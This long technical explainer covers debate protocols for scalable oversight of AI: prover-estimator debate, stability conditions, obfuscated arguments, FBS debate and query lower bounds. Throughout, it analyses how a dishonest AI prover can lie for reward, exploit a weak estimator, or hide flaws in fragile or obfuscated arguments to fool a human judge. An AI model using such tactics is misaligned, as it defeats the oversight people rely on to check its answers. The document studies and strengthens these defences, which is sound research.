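Bob gives the program a probability of 0 and spreads his doubt evenly over the blocks, as he did when one of the 625 blocks was broken. His estimate for the last block is again 0.9984, so Alice earns nothing until the judge's verdict, which gives her 0.0016, about a twentieth of the honest reward. Bob's error shrinks by a factor of five at each level while the stake only doubles, so the terms in the sum no longer cancel.

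The verifier could set rho to 5 instead. Alice would then be sure of her reward, but it would be only 1/5⁵, or 1/3,125.

### When honesty is Alice's best strategy

The completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward, but she can earn more by lying against a badly mistaken Bob. The rules do not require her later calls to agree with her opening answer. When Bob gives the drug a probability of 0.2, she could answer "no", which matches the draw four times in five and earns 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1. She could then call "too low" in every round and earn the same 0.2 as before, for a total of 0.3, compared with 0.225 for the honest answer.

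If Alice makes a habit of this, Bob can give such claims a probability of 1, so her false answers earn nothing. Honesty is her best strategy only if Bob has adapted to her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) chooses and commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other (the follower) will respond as well as possible. In an approximate equilibrium, each player's payoff may fall short of the best available by a small amount, alpha.

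For the equilibrium theorem, we first choose a tolerance *e*. Suppose that stability and A-provability each hold on all but a fraction *e*/rho^(*d*+1) of the questions, that alpha is smaller than this fraction, and that we allow Bob enough computing power to make eta, the leftover term in the soundness bound, no larger than this fraction. Then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, her answers are right with probability above 1 − 5*e*.

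The proof compares what Alice earns now with what she would earn by switching to the honest strategy. Let *w* be the fraction of questions that she now answers wrongly:

```
Her payoff now:       at most   (1 − w) / rho^(d+1)  +  eta  +  alpha
Her honest payoff:    at least  (1 − 2e) / rho^(d+1)
```

The upper line is the soundness bound, plus alpha because Bob's response may not be perfect. The lower line comes from completeness, minus an allowance for questions where stability or A-provability fails. In an approximate equilibrium, switching to honesty can gain her at most alpha, so

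*w* ≤ 2*e* + rho^(*d*+1) × (eta + 2 × alpha) < 2*e* + *e* + 2*e* = 5*e*.

### The price of 95% accuracy

With rho = 2, four levels and *e* = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if each of the two conditions fails on at most 0.01/32 of the questions, or one in 3,200. The limit is so strict because an honest Alice earns only 1/32 on a normal question but can lose the judge's whole stake of 1 when she is wrong about the last claim, which cancels her earnings from 32 normal questions.

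Deeper or more fragile arguments make the limit stricter still:

| rho | Levels | Honest reward | For 95% accuracy, each condition may fail on at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1 question in 800 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/32 | 1 question in 3,200 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/256 | 1 question in 25,600 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 1 question in 204,800 |

A-provability requires answering the original question correctly. The theorem therefore assumes that some strategy available to Alice answers about 99.97% of the questions correctly, and concludes that she will answer at least 95% correctly. It concerns whether the reward leads a model to give the correct answers it is capable of giving, and it does not apply to a model that can answer only 90% of the questions correctly.

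The rules offer a way to relax this, which the published theorem doesn't use. If Alice calls "about right" in every round, she keeps the opening reward and risks nothing afterwards. Suppose she does this on the 4% of questions where she knows that she has no stable argument or cannot answer some subclaim, and the theorem's conditions hold for the rest. Her honest payoff then falls by at most 4% of 1/32, and the same comparison limits her wrong answers to 4% + 5*e*, or 9%. This requires her to recognise those questions in advance.

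### Why the prover has to lead

Alice's honest strategy works against any strategy Bob uses, so she can commit to it before he chooses his. Bob cannot commit first, because the soundness proof constructs his estimates only after Alice's strategy is fixed.

In a similar type of game, the prover must not commit to its strategy first. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a verifier network trained to answer yes-or-no questions correctly and a prover network trained to make it answer "yes" regardless of the truth. If the prover commits first, the verifier learns to extract whatever information the prover's messages contain, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages with no information, which Anil and colleagues call "flooding the zone". If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only proofs it can check,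 and the prover does best by supplying correct ones.

The difference is that Anil and colleagues' prover gains nothing from a correct "no", while Alice chooses her own answer. Once Bob has adapted to her, she earns the opening reward only if that answer is right.

Both neural networks keep changing during training, so neither commits to a strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best response. Research on gradient descent-ascent, in which two players adjust their strategies in small steps, one to raise a payoff and the other to lower it, supports this advice. According to *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020), some Stackelberg equilibria are unstable when both players learn at the same speed, but the method converges if one learns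 faster than the other by a large enough finite factor.

That result concerns local equilibria, where no small change to a player's strategy helps. The theorem about Alice's accuracy makes the much stronger assumption that no strategy in the entire set would gain her more than alpha. Training could settle at a point where she still lies and only a large change to her strategy would reveal that honesty has a higher payoff. Li and colleagues say that, in practice, training is much more stable when each player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does. Honesty is not a dominant strategy for Alice here, as the 0.3 payoff for answering "no" shows.

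### How many debates training needs

Training can favour honesty only if the gap between an honest Alice's reward and a lying one's is detectable. Under the older rules, if Bob has to guess, he catches a lie in only one debate out of *q^d*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level and *d* is the number of levels. With five subclaims and four levels, that is one debate in 625.

In prover-estimator debate, the gap is of order 1/rho^*d*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of rho^*d* debates to get a useful signal. The opening reward adds another factor of rho, which brings the number to 32 debates for four levels with a rho of 2. Three levels of votes among 99 papers, with a rho of 4, need 256 debates instead of 970,299.

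This estimate does not allow for noise. Detecting a difference between two averages takes roughly (standard deviation / difference)² debates. When Alice hid one broken function among five, she gained 0.2 or lost 0.8, so the standard deviation was 0.4. A gap of 1/32 then takes about (0.4 × 32)² ≈ 160 debates, and a gap of 1/256 takes about 10,500. That is still about 90 times fewer than 970,299, but the saving for the smaller tree is now only a factor of four. If the noise stays this large as trees get deeper, the number of debates grows like rho^(2*d*), and the protocol beats random search only if rho² is smaller than *q*. There would be much less noise if Bob were nearly certain of his estimates, and right.

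A different scoring rule could not keep reducing the number of questions the judge must answer. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of rho^*d* questions to find a flawed subclaim.

### Judging success by the prover's payoff

Developers usually can't check Alice's answers, but they can see what she earns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using her average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. Rearranging the soundness bound gives

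```
share of correct answers  ≥  rho^(d+1) × (average payoff − eta − alpha)
```

Suppose again that rho = 2 and there are four levels, with eta and alpha both equal to 0.01/32. If Alice earns 1/32 on average, at least 98% of her answers are correct. If she earns 0.9/32, at least 88% are. Developers could use this inequality without knowing whether her arguments are stable, since it holds either way.

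It does require Bob to be within alpha of his best response. Against the Bob who gave the drug 0.2, Alice earned 0.3 with a false answer, more than the 0.125 that two honest players would produce. A high payoff may therefore mean only that Bob is weak. Developers could test for this by freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her payoff drops, he had not finished adapting, but even if it doesn't, training may have failed to find a better Bob.

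We also can't tell from a low payoff whether Alice is lying or is right but has only fragile arguments, like the honest Alice who earned 0.0016 for a program that worked. A negative average is easier to interpret, because Alice could have avoided it by calling "about right" in every round. In Guan and Hou's experiments, which used a somewhat different scoring rule, the prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero.

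Measuring the payoff precisely enough also takes many debates. Going from 95% to 100% accuracy changes the payoff by only 0.05/32, or about 0.0016 per debate. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes about 65,000 debates just to reduce the uncertainty in the average to that size, and each debate ends with a question for the judge.

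## Which true claims have stable arguments

The guarantee for honest provers is useful only if the claims people want checked have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that their work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The 2025 version of the paper gave a partial answer, a theorem showing how to turn an argument with enough independent evidence into a stable one. The July 2026 revision omits this theorem, which used the old definition of stability with a rho of 1/2. Under the new definition, the same construction can make an argument less stable.

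### Majority votes over independent evidence

The construction goes back to John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1950s how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. He used several copies of each part and took a majority vote of their outputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to the steps of an argument.

Suppose again that all five functions in a pull request work. Alice's plain argument has one subclaim per function, combined by the AND rule. To strengthen it, she offers five reviews of each function, each with its own evidence, and counts a function as correct if at least three of its reviews hold up. Her claim now has 25 subclaims, combined by an AND of five majority votes. If she splits the functions further, she repeats this at every level, and each level multiplies the evidence she needs by five. A tree with four levels needs 5⁴ = 625 separate pieces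 of evidence for every small judgement at the bottom.

The theorem also required each piece of evidence to be very likely right, even once the outcomes of all the other pieces were known. The proof works with pieces whose chance of being wrong is below *e*/(4*n*), where *e* is the error allowed in Bob's estimates and *n* is the length of the question in bits. If *e* is 0.1 and the question is 1,000 bits long, the limit is one in 40,000, which few published studies meet.

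With such evidence, errors shrink as they move up the tree. The old definition in effect assumed that Bob's doubts about different subclaims were independent. The new one lets him combine them however he likes. The table shows how often he can get the verdict on the pull request wrong if he doubts each subclaim by 10%:

| Alice's evidence | Independent doubts | Doubts combined as Bob likes | rho (2026) |
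|---|---|---|---|
| One review per function | 41% | 50% | 5 |
| Five reviews per function, majority vote | 4.2% | 83% | 8.3 |
| Ten overlapping tests, any seven enough | 1.3% | 25% | 2.5 |

In the second row, independent doubts give a wrong verdict 4.2% of the time. The old definition allowed 5% at a rho of 1/2, so it counted this step as stable. Bob reaches 83% by saying that three random reviews of the first function fail together with probability 1/6, and likewise for each other function, but never for two functions at once. Each review then fails only 10% of the time, but some function loses its majority in five cases out of six.

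Alice may know that her reviews are independent, but the rules don't let her dispute Bob's account of which reviews fail together. She can dispute only his probability for one subclaim at a time, and each of those probabilities is off by just 0.1.

More reviews don't help, because Bob can always say that all the reviews of one function fail together with probability *e*, and that the same happens to each of the other functions in separate cases. His verdict is then wrong with probability 5 × *e*. A claim that needs all of its *q* parts therefore has a rho of at least *q*, however many reviews each part gets.

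The overlapping tests in the last row do better because each one is evidence about the whole program. A prover who wants a stable argument needs several reasons to believe the conclusion, even if there are already several reasons to believe each step.

### Evidence that fails together

Sometimes the reviews do share a flaw. Suppose Alice's five reviewers are copies of one model that always overlooks a certain kind of bug. All five approve a function with that bug. If each subclaim is that one review found no problem, all the subclaims are true and the majority vote returns "correct", even though the function is broken. The soundness guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim.

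Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) caution that nobody can check independence by querying the judge. The judge looks at one piece of evidence at a time, so five independent approvals look the same as one approval copied five times. Anyone relying on the construction must establish independence another way, because the safety of the result depends on it. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask, as a question for experiments, whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if the pieces are independent.

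A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out how much damage a shared flaw can do. If a single flaw makes all the pieces fail together with probability *p*, the majority vote is wrong with probability *p*, however many pieces there are. With a *p* of 10%:

| Pieces of evidence | Wrong majority if pieces fail independently | If all fail together | Worst case |
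|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% | 18.3% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 10% | 19.1% |

The last column corrects an error in the post, which treats total failure as the worst case. As with Bob's doubts about the five studies, a flaw does more harm if it occurs more often but makes only just over half of the pieces wrong each time. If there are many pieces, the majority can then be wrong almost 20% of the time.

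Weaker connections matter too. Let *c* be the correlation between the errors of any two pieces, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. The share of wrong pieces among *n* then varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent ones:

```
effective number of pieces  =  n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)
```

If *c* is 0.01, then 100 pieces are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to 91. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/*c*, which is 100.

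This formula is correct, but it measures only how much the share of wrong pieces varies, and a majority vote can be far less reliable than the formula would imply. With 100 independent pieces, each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in 10²² cases. With a correlation of 0.01, even a vote over a vast number of pieces can be wrong in about one in 180 cases (0.56%). This happens if a rare flaw makes just over half of the pieces wrong that often, and slightly fewer than 10% fail independently the rest of the time. Someone who checked single pieces would still find the usual error rate of 10%.

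The post suggests auditing many past debates to estimate the correlation, and distrusting any vote whose possible failure rate is too high. Its author concedes that a patient adversary could build a clean record first. Auditors would also need to know which past verdicts were wrong, which is the main difficulty for questions that people cannot check.

### Votes, chains and proofs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect rho to be a small constant wherever people settle a question by combining many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They calculate rho for the medical literature on a drug, but not for law.

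Real arguments in both fields mix votes with chains. A court may hear a dozen witnesses on one point, but a conviction for theft requires proof of every element of the offence, including that the defendant took the item and that it belonged to someone else. A literature review may take a vote over studies, but each study is sound only if the researchers assigned patients at random, recorded the results honestly and analysed them correctly. If there are five such conditions, rho is 5 at that step. The protocol uses one rho for the whole debate, so the verifier has to set it to 5 even if the vote over the studies needs only 2. With two levels, this lowers the honest reward from 1/8 to 1/125.

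The value of rho differs enormously between kinds of claim:

| True claim | What it depends on | rho |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support the drug (66 do) | A majority | 3.9 |
| The defendant committed an offence with four elements | All four elements | 4 |
| Every passage of a 100-passage contract is acceptable | All 100 passages | 100 |
| A 1,000-line proof is correct | All 1,000 lines | 1,000 |
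| The contract has an unacceptable passage (exactly one is) | That one passage | 1 |

An argument that something is wrong, such as that a program has a bug, can be very stable, but an argument that nothing is wrong is fragile unless the prover finds evidence about the system as a whole. This is awkward for oversight, because people often want it to assure them that nothing is wrong.

The contract example comes from the 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi reuse it in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies protocols with a single prover. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. Li and colleagues note that robustness also limits rho. If a verdict stays the same when any tenth of the answers change, rho is at most about 10. We can therefore bound rho with only a rough idea of how many answers could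 be wrong without affecting the verdict.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that many natural tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for a single question on which people make independent mistakes, but it doesn't make the contract robust in their sense. With one reader per passage, changing one answer out of 100 reverses the verdict, and with five readers per passage it takes three out of 500, which is a smaller fraction. They also cite a proof that if the output depends on every judgement being right, a checker working with a single prover would need to check them all.

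Debaters may be able to handle mathematical proofs differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into two classes: those that depend very precisely on individual subclaims, such as mathematical proofs, and those that do not, such as scientific findings from noisy evidence. Debaters could then write their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and debate only the fuzzier subclaims. The computer would accept or reject a 1,000-line proof as a whole, so Bob could no longer put a little doubt on each line.

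Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they had in mind, so that question is left to debate. Many important claims also fit neither class, and the proposal doesn't help with those that depend on long chains of fuzzy judgements. For example, every passage of a contract has to be acceptable, just as every line of a proof has to be correct, but no program can decide whether a passage is acceptable. A program also can't decide whether each step of a twenty-step plan will go as expected, though the plan works only if they all do.

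A claim needs only one stable argument, even if all its other arguments are fragile. But Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim in that argument. This requirement can conflict with stability, because wide votes are stable but require her to know many answers. In the literature of 99 papers, the verdict would stay the same despite 16 mistakes about the supporting papers, but the completeness theorem still assumes that Alice judges every paper correctly. If she is wrong about one and the debate ends on that paper, she can lose the judge's whole stake.

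### Whether the obfuscation problem is solved

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes called the formal work a big accomplishment, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten oversight methods that split problems into parts. She found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. They kept the title in the 2026 revision, but in its abstract they claim only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

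Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why. He could understand it if people had already seen obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, but he expected the result to be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way. Her original account with Christiano had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved its examples.

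Her physics examples show why. The honest arguments were long and depended on many statements, and the two sides' probabilities at the leaves differed by at most about four percentage points. If an argument needs all 25 of its statements to be true, Bob can reject its conclusion outright by giving each statement a 4% chance of being false, provided that exactly one statement is false in each case. An honest prover with such an argument is hardly better off than the honest debaters were in 2020.

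Pfau's view is compatible with this. A judge who gets soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated also ignores every long honest argument. Prover-estimator debate rewards long honest arguments if they are stable, which the older recursive rules could not guarantee when both debaters had limited computing power. It splits the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano worried about into stable ones, which it can reward, and fragile ones, which it still cannot. Irving wrote that he agreed with Barnes's first comment, so the authors and their main critic do not dispute the theorem. They are unsure how many important questions fall into each group.

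Barnes was optimistic partly because her recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. In another comment, she pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with the factors of a large number, but it may often be hard, and people may be able to tell when it is. A judge who knew that obfuscation was hard on some topic could trust long arguments about it.

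The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Someone arguing about a melting iceberg with a stone inside it could work through the forces, calculate an example with round numbers, and freeze a pebble into an ice cube to check the water level in a glass. Each of these supports the whole conclusion, and a majority of three that all agree has a rho of only 1.5. But working through the forces still takes a chain of steps, so that line of evidence may itself be fragile.

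Barnes challenged the hope that stable arguments usually exist with an example from Paul Christiano's *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem*. Suppose a model has read a lot of English and Klingon, but no translations between them, and nobody speaks both. The model probably understands both languages well enough to translate, but it would struggle to prove to an English speaker that a particular translation is right.

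The model has plenty of evidence in its favour, because every Klingon text that makes sense in translation counts, but all of it depends on the same dictionary. If the model had swapped the words for "left" and "right" throughout, nearly every text would still make sense, and all the translations that used those words would be wrong. The judge cannot check any word without trusting the meanings of others. Barnes conceded that cases like this may be relatively rare, and neither Pfau nor Irving disputed the example.

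### Testing whether the prover understands her own argument

Barnes would also accept an alternative to requiring stable arguments, which is a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would easily find any flaw. An honest Alice could then win with a long and fragile argument. In the large-number example, mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a lemma in the proof of a primality test is right, but nobody has similar concepts for deciding which interval contains a factor.

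*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one way to test whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblems she creates. Whenever she splits a problem, Bob may challenge her to solve related subproblems. Bob writes these himself, so he can build them around solutions he already knows, even when such problems are generally too hard for him. In the debate about RSA-2048, he could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask Alice which of five intervals contains the smaller one. If she cannot do better than guessing, the judge has no reason to trust what she says about the intervals for RSA-2048.

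The test concerns what Alice knows, which is the A-provability half of the completeness condition, so it could in principle rescue honest but fragile arguments. The post gives examples of the idea succeeding and failing. The test needs related problems with planted answers. Anyone can produce these for factoring by multiplying primes, but it is much less clear how Bob would do so for a physics problem or a legal contract. Barnes also noted that no protocol of this kind would reach everything a model knows, because a model may know things without having an argument for them that people can understand.

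### The proof-advice proposal

Pfau agreed that researchers should study how often a stable argument exists. He already expects language models to generalize well enough from checkable tasks to be usable on questions that are harder to check. He argued that the main practical issue is how many resources it takes to make them more reliable through debate on questions such as which experiment to run next. If stable arguments for such questions are rare or very hard to find, the protocol will not help much.

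He proposed a dataset of "proof advice" problems as a stand-in for research advice. Each question has the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters can see the proof in the book, but the judge cannot. The book contains the right answer, so the experimenters can score every debate.

The fundamental theorem of algebra, which states that every non-constant polynomial with complex coefficients has a complex root, is a good example because it has many proofs. Suppose that a textbook proves it with Liouville's theorem, a result about functions that stay within fixed limits, and the honest debater says so. The dishonest debater can present a correct proof that uses Rouché's theorem and claim that it is the one in the book. Checking the mathematics would not settle which proof the book uses, so the honest debater has to argue from what Pfau calls "research taste", for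 instance that one proof is shorter or more natural at that point in the course.

Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like here. The honest debater might point out that Liouville's theorem appears a few pages earlier, that the exercises use it again, and that other textbooks for the same course take the same approach. But one author planned both the chapter order and the exercises, and textbook authors copy each other. Shared causes like these make a vote look more reliable than it is.

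Such a dataset would show how often a debater who knows the answer can find an argument with a wide margin, at least for questions of taste in mathematics. It would be less informative about contracts or code, where the difficulty is usually that many things all have to be right.

Barnes and Irving discussed how to design experiments that could detect obfuscated arguments. Irving said that later studies of scalable oversight, with or without debate, had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, which left researchers with little reason to look into the details. He hoped to see more experiments with human participants and more datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and experiments that test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably. Many experiments instead test whether debate beats a baseline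 by a statistically significant margin, which requires so many debates that each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving had made a similar point to Pfau a few weeks earlier, saying that this high standard set Barnes's 2020 experiments apart from some of those that followed.

In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list the question of when debaters can achieve stability as open, both for well-defined classes of problems and for messy real debates. They also ask whether the condition is necessary.

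## A later protocol for the same arguments and a limit on all of them

The three researchers who corrected the stability condition published a second protocol with Brown-Cohen in October 2026. It covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but Bob no longer estimates probabilities. Instead, Alice states which of her subclaims are true, and Bob picks one of them at random for the next round. Li and colleagues call this FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, the smallest rho for which a step is stable. They also prove that no protocol can check fragile arguments efficiently if it treats human judgement as a black box.

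### Stating answers instead of estimating them

As before, everyone knows the aggregation rule, the number of levels *d* and the limit rho in advance. Alice answers the question yes or no. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. If the aggregation rule, applied to these answers, does not return the answer she gave for the claim, she loses.
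2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the step, taking her answers as given. If it is above rho, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. That subclaim becomes the next claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

After *d* rounds the judge settles the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

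Alice's obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 fails at step 2. Her claim that none of the five intervals contains a factor has a sensitivity of 5 under the AND rule. If the limit is 2, she loses immediately, and Bob doesn't need to locate the factor. An honest Alice who claims that all five functions in a pull request work loses for the same reason.

Bob can carry out this check because it concerns the answers Alice has given. He doesn't need to know whether they are true.

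### How Bob chooses a subclaim

The definition of fractional block sensitivity puts weights on sensitive blocks, the sets of subclaims whose reversal flips the verdict. The dual program puts weights on the subclaims themselves:

```
minimise     t_1 + t_2 + ... + t_q

subject to   t_i ≥ 0 for every subclaim i
             the sum of t_i over the subclaims in B  ≥  1,
             for every sensitive block B
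```

Both programs have the same optimum. Bob solves this one and picks each subclaim with probability *t_i* divided by the total.

Suppose Alice says that studies 1 to 4 support the drug and study 5 does not. Every sensitive block contains at least two of the first four studies, so a weight of 1/2 on each of those four and 0 on study 5 satisfies the constraints. The total weight is 2, which is optimal, so Bob picks each of the first four studies with probability 1/4. If most studies do not support the drug, Alice must have answered falsely about at least two of those four, and Bob picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/2.

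The weights can differ. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the studies tested the dose now on sale. A mistake about the dose would overturn the verdict by itself, so that subclaim needs a weight of 1, and the total weight rises to 3. Bob then picks the dose subclaim a third of the time and each of the four supporting studies a sixth of the time.

### The chance of catching a false answer

Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is false and that she passes both checks.

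1. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. It can't be empty, because the rule would have turned correct answers into the correct verdict.
2. Reversing her answers in *B* makes them all correct, and the rule then returns the opposite verdict. So *B* is a sensitive block.
3. The weights in *B* therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most rho. Bob picks a subclaim from *B* with probability at least 1/rho.
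4. If he does, Alice starts the next round with another false answer to defend.

Over *d* rounds, the chance that she either fails a check or reaches the judge with a false answer is at least

1/rho × 1/rho × … × 1/rho = 1/rho^*d*.

This holds for any strategy Alice could use, even if she has unlimited computing power, because Bob makes each draw after she has committed to her answers.

With rho = 2 and four levels, a false answer has at least a 1 in 16 chance of losing each run. To check a particular answer, one can repeat the debate and accept the answer only if Alice wins every time. The chance that a false answer survives *n* runs is at most (15/16)^*n*, which falls below 5% after 47 runs and below 1% after 72. The judge answers at most one question per run, compared with 625 to check every leaf. Remembering earlier runs doesn't help Alice, because Bob draws afresh each time.

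Most of this saving comes from the ban on fragile arguments. If every vote in the tree splits four to one, a false answer at the top requires at least 2⁴ = 16 false leaves. Someone who picked leaves at random would have a 95% chance of finding a false one after 116 questions. Bob's weights reduce that to 47 questions. Alice's work shrinks less than the judge's, because different runs follow different branches. Over 47 runs she would have to write out roughly 270 of the tree's 780 subclaims, even if she reused her earlier splits.

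### Compared with prover-estimator debate

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's statement about a subclaim | Bob's estimate is too high, about right or too low | The subclaim is true or false |
| Choice of the next subclaim | Alice's | A random draw by Bob |
| Bob's task | Estimates that Alice cannot exploit | A small linear program |
| Guarantee against false answers | On average over questions | On every question |
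| Type of solution | Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as leader | Dominant strategies |

The guarantee for individual questions matters most when one answer is especially important. In prover-estimator debate, Alice could keep gaining from a false claim about one pull request, because her losses came on others. In FBS debate, every run on that pull request carries at least the same risk for her. A developer worried about a change to a security system can therefore become more certain about it by running more debates.

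Bob's job is also far easier. The published construction of an estimator might have to run Alice's model more than 10¹⁶ times on one question. In FBS debate, Bob only needs to understand how the verdict depends on the subclaims. With five subclaims, his linear program has at most 31 sensitive blocks, and for votes he can use a formula, so a short program could play his part. A trained Bob would still be useful if he could sometimes recognise a false answer, since he could then pick that subclaim. Letting him choose doesn't hurt an honest Alice, who wins whichever subclaim he picks.

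She is certain to win if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. These two conditions are the same as in prover-estimator debate, but here dishonesty never gives her a better result than honesty, whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues conclude that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to adapt to the other. For Bob this is only approximately true, and only after many runs. In a single run, a Bob who knows that study 2 is the weak point does better by picking it than by drawing at random.

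Training should need fewer debates too. An honest Alice always wins, and a dishonest one loses at least one debate in 16. By the same rough formula, detecting this gap takes about 15 debates, compared with about 160 for prover-estimator debate. In general the number grows like rho^*d* rather than rho^(2*d*), so FBS debate beats random search whenever rho is smaller than *q*.

### When the truth has only a fragile argument

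FBS debate does worse on questions where the true answer has no stable argument. Suppose three of five studies support a drug, the judge can check each study directly, and the limit on sensitivity is 2. If Alice truthfully says that studies 1 to 3 support the drug, a mistake about any one of them would overturn her conclusion. The sensitivity is therefore 3, which is over the limit, so she loses at once.

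She can instead lie and say that only study 1 supports the drug. She is then claiming a four-to-one vote against it, which passes the check. Her answers about studies 2 and 3 are false, and Bob picks one of those half the time. So she wins half the debates by lying and none by telling the truth. With four levels, she could win up to 15 of 16 debates with this kind of lie.

Repeating the debate shrinks the liar's chance of winning, but never below the honest debater's chance, which is zero. Li and colleagues' claim that honesty is the best policy on each question therefore holds only if the question has a stable argument that Alice can answer. In prover-estimator debate, a liar earns almost nothing on average, even when the truth is fragile.

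One remedy would be to let Alice decline to answer. The published rules require a yes or a no, but a developer could give her a small reward for declining. If a win over 47 runs is worth 1, lying on such a question earns at most 0.05 on average, so a reward of 0.1 would make declining the better choice.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate needs a condition like stability. Li and colleagues partly answer this question with a lower bound on the amount of checking.

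They make the task as easy as possible for the honest side. Bob is honest and works together with the judge as a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree from the start and can question Alice freely, but it can learn the answer to a leaf only by querying the judgment oracle. Every query counts, whether a person answers it or Bob predicts what a person would say. Suppose that each step in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least rho. Then a checker that errs with probability at most *e*, whatever the answers to the leaves turn out to be, needs at least

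(1 − 2*e*) × rho^*d*

queries. With rho = 2, four levels and an error rate of 5%, this is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, so at least 15 queries. FBS debate uses 47, about three times as many.

The drug example with one level shows why the bound holds. Consider three possible worlds:

| World | Studies that support the drug | Do most studies support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes |
| B | 3 and 4 | No |
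| C | 1 and 2 | No |

Alice claims in all three worlds that studies 1 to 4 support the drug. A question about study 1 or 2 exposes her in world B but not in world C, and a question about study 3 or 4 exposes her in world C but not in world B. A checker with one question must therefore miss the lie at least half the time in either world B or world C.

The general proof uses the packing weights from the definition of fractional block sensitivity to choose where the lie might be. If the weights add up to *R*, one can draw a sensitive block at random so that each leaf is in it with probability at most 1/*R*. A checker that asks *m* questions then hits the block with probability at most *m*/*R*. In a tree, nesting such blocks makes *R* at least rho^*d*.

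For an AND tree of width 5 and depth 4, rho is 5 and the bound is of order 5⁴ = 625 queries, which is also the number of leaves. Fragile arguments therefore take many queries to check under any rules, not only those of the two protocols. The bound applies to each tree separately, so no fragile tree is an exception. A claim may still have a different argument with a lower rho.

The bound limits the total amount of checking, but people don't have to do all of it. In doubly-efficient debate, a person answers only one question, after Bob has predicted human judgement up to 625 times.

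### Assumptions a better protocol could drop

The proof requires every leaf to be a different question. If all five subclaims of an AND reduced to the same question, one answer would settle them all. Real arguments often have some of this repetition, as when a contract uses the same clause in twenty places.

It also treats the judge as a black box, so any pattern of answers is possible and knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next. Human judgement has more structure: a person who accepts one hospital's record-keeping will probably accept the same system at another hospital. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open the black box completely, because that would be like reading the code that produces human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

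Finally, the bound assumes that Alice can do as much computation as she needs to answer every question in world B just as she would in world A. A real Alice may not manage this, and Bob might be able to exploit her limits. One attempt to do so is to ask her to solve related problems with planted answers, as in the test with a product of two known primes. Whether a protocol of this kind can get past the bound in general is an open problem.

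### Proofs with a single prover

A protocol may not need a second AI if a short program can play Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on one of two AIs being truthful, and they design protocols with a single prover. Their main results cover robust computations, meaning those whose output stays the same when up to a fraction *e* of the human judgements are changed.

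The most efficient of these protocols for robust computations uses cryptography:

1. Alice runs the whole computation and lists every question it puts to the judge, with the answers. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. She can later reveal single entries, but she can no longer change them.
2. She proves that the computation, given the answers on her list, produces the output she claims. Existing cryptographic proofs can do this, because the answers are now fixed data.
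3. The verifier chooses 2/*e* entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge checks the answers.

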